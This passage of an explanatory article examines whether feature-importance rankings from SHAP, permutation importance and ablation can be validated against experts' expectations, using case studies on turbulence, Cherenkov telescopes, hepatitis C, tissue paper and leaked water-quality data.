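2. The model has learned the real relation between the features and the outcome.
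3. The experts' expectation is correct.

If all three conditions hold, and the experts mean the same thing by "importance" as the method does, the ranking will match their expectations. A mismatch therefore shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one. A match doesn't confirm them all, because a ranking can look right even when one of the conditions fails.

### How each condition can fail

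Suppose a linear rent model uses only floor area, while an expert expects both floor area and the number of rooms to matter. Conditional removal will seem to confirm the expectation, because it also credits features correlated with the ones the model uses. If the two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the number of rooms gets a mean absolute contribution 72% as large as that of floor area. Adding a room to a flat without changing its floor area would not change the predicted rent, though the expert might conclude from these contributions that it would raise it.

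A model can also use a sensible-looking feature that it should not have. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, describes a prominent paper that predicted hypertension using features that included whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. A doctor would not be surprised to see these drugs at the top of a ranking. However, they cannot help predict hypertension in a patient who has not yet been diagnosed, so they make the model look more accurate than it would be in a clinic. This is a case of data leakage, in which a model uses information it would not have in real use.

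Expectations can also be wrong, so rejecting a model for its unusual rankings can mean rejecting an accurate one. Pierzyna, Basu and Saathof (2025), in *OTCliM*, used boosted trees to predict the strength of optical turbulence at 17 weather stations in New York State. Optical turbulence is small variations in the air that blur telescope images and disrupt laser links. Standard theory gives a large role to sensible heat flux, the heat exchanged between the ground and the air, and most of the models ranked it second. The models for two rooftop stations, in Brooklyn and Queens, relied on it less than average and more on wind direction, yet they were among the most accurate at their own sites. The correlation between predicted and measured turbulence was about 0.87 in Queens, compared with an average of 0.78.

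### Dividing credit in tiny models

In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation of a model should match the explanations of people who understand that model. They reported two user studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, the fever-and-cough task, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2. In the second, 52 people read a story about three men and divided the men's earnings among them. The men earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The first answered five questions correctly, the second four and the third none, so they earned 5 dollars.

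The Shapley values in the second task are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. Either of the first two men could have earned 4 dollars without the other, so they share that amount equally, and the first man gets the fifth dollar. As in the first study, the participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods, which included DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks. Lundberg and Lee compared the methods with the most common answer in each study, which hides how much the participants disagreed.

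Simpler rules would give much the same answers. Fever and cough play identical roles, so splitting the score of 2 equally gives the Shapley values. Dividing the 5 dollars in proportion to the men's scores gives 2.78, 2.22 and 0 dollars, which round to 3, 2 and 0. The studies therefore show that Shapley values can agree with people's sense of fair credit, but not that people follow the reasoning behind the Shapley formula.

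The participants also knew the complete rule behind each result. They needed no medical knowledge and did not judge a ranking of features in a model trained on data. An expert who assesses a random forest, by contrast, knows the field but not the model.

### Experts' grades for tissue paper

In *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi used the judgement of real experts. Their data covered more than 650 production tests from Koerber Tissue, which builds machines for making tissue paper. A neural network used 15 features to predict whether the finished paper's bulk was low, medium or high, and 17 features to predict the same for its resistance. Production experts and data analysts agreed on a grade of low, medium or high for how informative each feature should be. They gave the top grade to the type of product, the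 number of layers and whether the raw paper was structured.

The researchers compared these grades with Kernel SHAP and with BoCSoR, a measure of their own. For each case close to the boundary between two classes, BoCSoR finds a similar case that the network puts in the other class, then changes one feature at a time back to its original value. A feature is important if this change often restores the original class.

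Alfeo and colleagues scored a ranking by converting it into grades. The experts graded three features high, so the top three in the ranking counted as high, and the remaining positions were divided in the same way. The score is the share of features whose grade matches the experts' grade. A random ranking would score 36% on average for bulk and 38% for resistance.

Both methods matched the experts well for bulk, where BoCSoR did better for two of the three classes and SHAP for the other. Both scored slightly lower for resistance, where BoCSoR always did better. Alfeo and colleagues treat the experts' grades as the true importances, but the experts judged what should matter for the paper being produced, not what the network used. The network also made errors, especially for resistance, and the researchers say this partly explains the lower scores. If the network neglected a feature that matters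 in production, a correct explanation would score lower for reporting this. BoCSoR's better match is therefore not evidence that it describes the network more accurately than Kernel SHAP.

### A simulation with a known order

In a simulation, researchers choose the real relation between the features and the outcome, so they know which ranking to expect. In *AI-Enabled Digital Phenotyping for Personalized Risk Stratification in Internet Gaming Disorder*, Kranas, Paxinou and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 virtual players with four features. Each player's risk score was a weighted sum of the features, measured in standard deviations, plus random noise. They labeled the 20% with the highest scores as at elevated risk, then swapped 5% of all labels to imitate errors in diagnosis. They trained a random forest on 800 players and calculated permutation importance on the other 200 as the average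 loss of AUC.

| Feature | Weight in the risk score | Impurity-based importance | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching between applications | 1.05 | 44.4% | 0.088 |
| Share of play late at night | 0.85 | 40.5% | 0.081 |
| Average session length | 0.15 | 12.2% | 0.027 |
| Sessions per week | 0.05 | 2.9% | −0.001 |

Both measures recovered the order of the weights. Kranas and colleagues call this a positive control, a test in which a sound procedure should find a known effect. The test is fairly easy, because the two largest weights are more than five times the other two. A method that separated the two pairs but guessed the order within each would rank all four correctly a quarter of the time.

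The researchers repeated the analysis with between 0% and 20% of the labels swapped. Impurity-based importance ranked application switching first at every level, even at 20%, where the forest's AUC had fallen from 0.99 to 0.67. Permutation importance ranked late-night play first at 10%. The two features have a correlation of 0.67 and similar weights, so this one change in order is weak evidence that permutation importance is less stable.

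Kranas and colleagues did not use SHAP, but their data and code are public, so other researchers could test Kernel SHAP on the same forest. The team stresses that the simulation cannot show which habits indicate a gaming disorder in real players, because they chose the weights themselves.

### Telescopes and turbulence

In the physical sciences, theory often predicts which features should matter. Cherenkov telescopes record the faint flashes of light that particle showers produce in the atmosphere. Astronomers use random forests to separate showers started by gamma rays from the far more common ones started by cosmic rays. Gamma-ray showers are narrower, so image width should be a strong feature.

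Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026), in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, compare impurity-based importance, permutation importance and SHAP with ablation, which means refitting the model without a feature and measuring how much performance falls. They describe how Tree SHAP works but give no SHAP ranking. In favor of ablation, they argue that the other measures show what a trained model relies on, while astronomers usually want to know how much worse they would do without a feature. Refitting also avoids testing the model on the unrealistic combinations of values that shuffling creates.

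They measured performance with the quality factor, the share of gamma rays kept divided by the square root of the share of background kept. On simulated images from a single telescope, removing width lowered the random forest's quality factor from 4.04 by 1.03, the largest drop for any feature. With several telescopes, the results depended on the model:

| Model | Quality factor with all features | Loss without width | Most important feature |
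|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 5.79 | 1.44 | width |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 6.73 | 0.13 | a distance measure |

The random forest's feature ranking matches the physical expectation much more clearly, but LightGBM separates the showers better. An astronomer who chose the model whose ranking better matched theory would therefore choose the less accurate one.

Width also shows a limit of ablation, because removing its column does not remove the information in it. Another feature, density, is calculated from the image's brightness, width and length, so the remaining columns still determine the width exactly. The forest's loss shows that it could not easily recover the width from them. LightGBM may have recovered it more easily, which would explain its small loss.

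Theory also suggests that the concentration of light should help, since gamma-ray images tend to be more concentrated. Removing this feature did not lower performance on the simulated data, and sometimes improved it slightly. Pagliaro and La Barbera attribute this to the feature's overlap with those that describe the image's shape. The expectation can still be right, because a feature may be informative by itself but add nothing to the others. Pagliaro and La Barbera regard their results as preliminary and note that concentration might be more useful in real images.

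In the turbulence study, Pierzyna and colleagues used SHAP to check whether their models were physically consistent. They trained 85 models, one for each station and year, and ranked the features by mean absolute contribution on the training data. Solar and heat radiation, sensible heat flux, cloud cover and the change in wind speed with height ranked highly. Theory predicts this, because rising warm air and differences in wind speed drive turbulence. However, the researchers had chosen most of their roughly 40 features for their links to these two processes, so many other rankings would also have looked physically plausible.

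Pierzyna and colleagues predicted that the urban models would do poorly elsewhere because they relied on features that mattered little at other stations. To test this, they applied every model to every other station. In half of these tests, the correlation fell by no more than 16% from its value at the model's own station, but the urban models did badly outside the city. The Brooklyn model, which had the most unusual ranking, transferred worst. Because the prediction could have failed, its success is better evidence for the value of SHAP than a plausible ranking is. The evidence is still only moderate, since the researchers already expected rooftop stations in a city to behave differently.

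### Different models of the same patients

Even if a ranking matches medical knowledge, another model trained on the same data may rank the features differently. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) trained five models on the records of 615 people to distinguish blood donors from patients with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. Alalawi then ranked 12 features by mean absolute contribution over the same 50 test cases, using Tree SHAP for a random forest and two boosted-tree models, and Kernel SHAP with 30 background points for logistic regression and a support vector machine.

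| Models compared | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| Two tree-based models | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Logistic regression and support vector machine | 0.70 |
| Logistic regression and a tree-based model | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| Support vector machine and a tree-based model | 0.52 to 0.57 |

The models agreed better on the leading features than on the full order. All five models ranked the enzyme AST first and had ALP, GGT and cholinesterase among their top five. Two random lists of five features out of 12 would share only about two on average. Doctors already use these four enzymes to assess the liver, so the leading features also match expectations.

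Part of the disagreement among the models may come from the estimator, because the tree-based models used Tree SHAP and the other two used Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP's default feature selection would also have set at least two of the 12 contributions to zero in every explanation. But the estimator cannot explain all of the disagreement, because logistic regression and the support vector machine both used Kernel SHAP and still had a rho of only 0.70.

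Agreement among the five models makes it less likely that AST ranks first because of one algorithm. It does not rule out a fault in the data, which would affect all five. The patients came from a single institution, and only 75 of them had liver disease. Alalawi cites an earlier study that ranked AST first with a different method, but it used the same dataset, so it is not independent confirmation.

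### Selective acceptance and the case for expectations

The main objection to judging rankings by how well they match expectations is that people tend to accept whatever confirms their beliefs. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023) applies this objection to feature contributions, including SHAP values, and argues that comparing explanations with intuition is useful only if researchers measure the match in a structured way.

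Practitioners do appear to rely on intuition. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would trust. A better fit with their intuition made up 32% of the reasons they gave for preferring one explanation. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

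Expectations can also change to fit an explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants thought aloud while using a model's explanations. They looked for signs that a prediction was wrong, but sometimes revised their own view of a feature instead. Someone who does this may later report that the explanation matches their expectations, even though they held a different view before seeing it.

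The hepatitis study contains an example of uneven interpretation. Alalawi also calculated which changes in blood values would move one patient's predicted stage from cirrhosis to hepatitis. These included higher albumin, which fits a recovering liver, and higher AST and GGT, which do not. Alalawi interprets the albumin change as consistent with better liver function and the other two as mere movements towards the model's decision boundary, even though all three came from the same calculation on the same model.

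Checking a ranking against prior knowledge has exposed errors that accuracy scores did not reveal. In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) audited the first release of their water-quality dataset. A random forest had reached a macro-F1 of 0.994 (a score with a maximum of 1 that gives every class equal weight). But SHAP assigned 99.7% of the importance to the columns that defined the water-quality label and to altered copies of them. The label was assigned using thresholds on eight of the input columns, so the forest had only reconstructed a rule that the researchers already knew.

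The audit found a second leak. The sensors took a reading every second or two, so a random split put almost identical readings in the training and test data. On a later release, the same kind of forest scored 0.976 with a random split and 0.341 when it was trained on earlier readings and tested on later ones.

The researchers found the ranking suspicious because they knew how the label had been made. A water engineer without that knowledge might have been reassured by the importance of chlorine and cloudiness, which were among the eight columns. Domain expectations are therefore more useful for finding leaks through implausible features than through plausible ones, such as the blood-pressure drugs. Even an odd feature needs investigation before anyone calls it a leak. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) gives the example of a patient ID, which leaks information only if the numbering is linked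 to patients' conditions. The paper also notes that explanation methods usually work on trained models, so they can locate a leak but not prevent it.

The objection and the defence concern different uses of expectations. A surprising ranking gives researchers a reason to look for an error, which they can then confirm by other means, as Neji and colleagues did with a new split. Researchers usually stop looking when a ranking matches their expectations, so any error behind it is likely to remain.

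### Stronger checks

Experts can record their expectations before anyone calculates the ranking, so that they cannot adjust them afterwards to fit it. They should also decide in advance how to score the match, so that they can compare it with chance. If an expert names the three most important of 12 features, a random ranking has a 0.5% chance of placing all three in its top three and a 13% chance of placing at least two there. It also helps to name features that should not matter, because a ranking is unlikely to contradict a long list of plausible features.

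An analyst can test an importance ranking by adding a feature unrelated to the outcome and seeing where it ranks. A shuffled copy of a real feature works well, and the actual impurity reduction method uses such copies. If real features rank below the copy, their positions are not evidence that they matter.

To test one feature formally, the analyst shuffles it, refits the model and records the feature's importance, and does this 19 times. If the feature is unrelated to the outcome and to the other features, its original importance has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest of the 20 values. Shuffling also helps explain a suspiciously important ID. An ID that leaked information would lose much of its importance when shuffled, unlike the *Titanic* passenger ID.

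Adding noise features to the data cannot reveal a leak by itself, because a leaked feature does predict the outcome in the available data and will easily outrank the noise.

Refitting the model without a feature shows whether the model needs that feature to predict well. The analyst should measure the loss in performance on separate test data. If the loss is small, the analyst should repeat the comparison with several random seeds, because two forests trained on the same columns also differ slightly. Retraining without all the top-ranked features, as Liu and colleagues did, tests the ranking as a whole. Krishna and colleagues call this approach "Remove and Retrain" and point out that analysts often lack the model access it requires.

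Removing a feature to test its importance can give a misleading result when related features remain. In the water data, removing 20 altered copies of the sensor columns lowered the forest's score only from 0.996 to 0.987, because the eight columns that defined the label were still there. If two columns carry the same information, removing either one may not lower the score, even when removing both makes the model much worse. Analysts should therefore also remove related features as a group. To test for a suspected leak, they need to remove every column that contains the leaked information, then check the model on data from a later period or another site.
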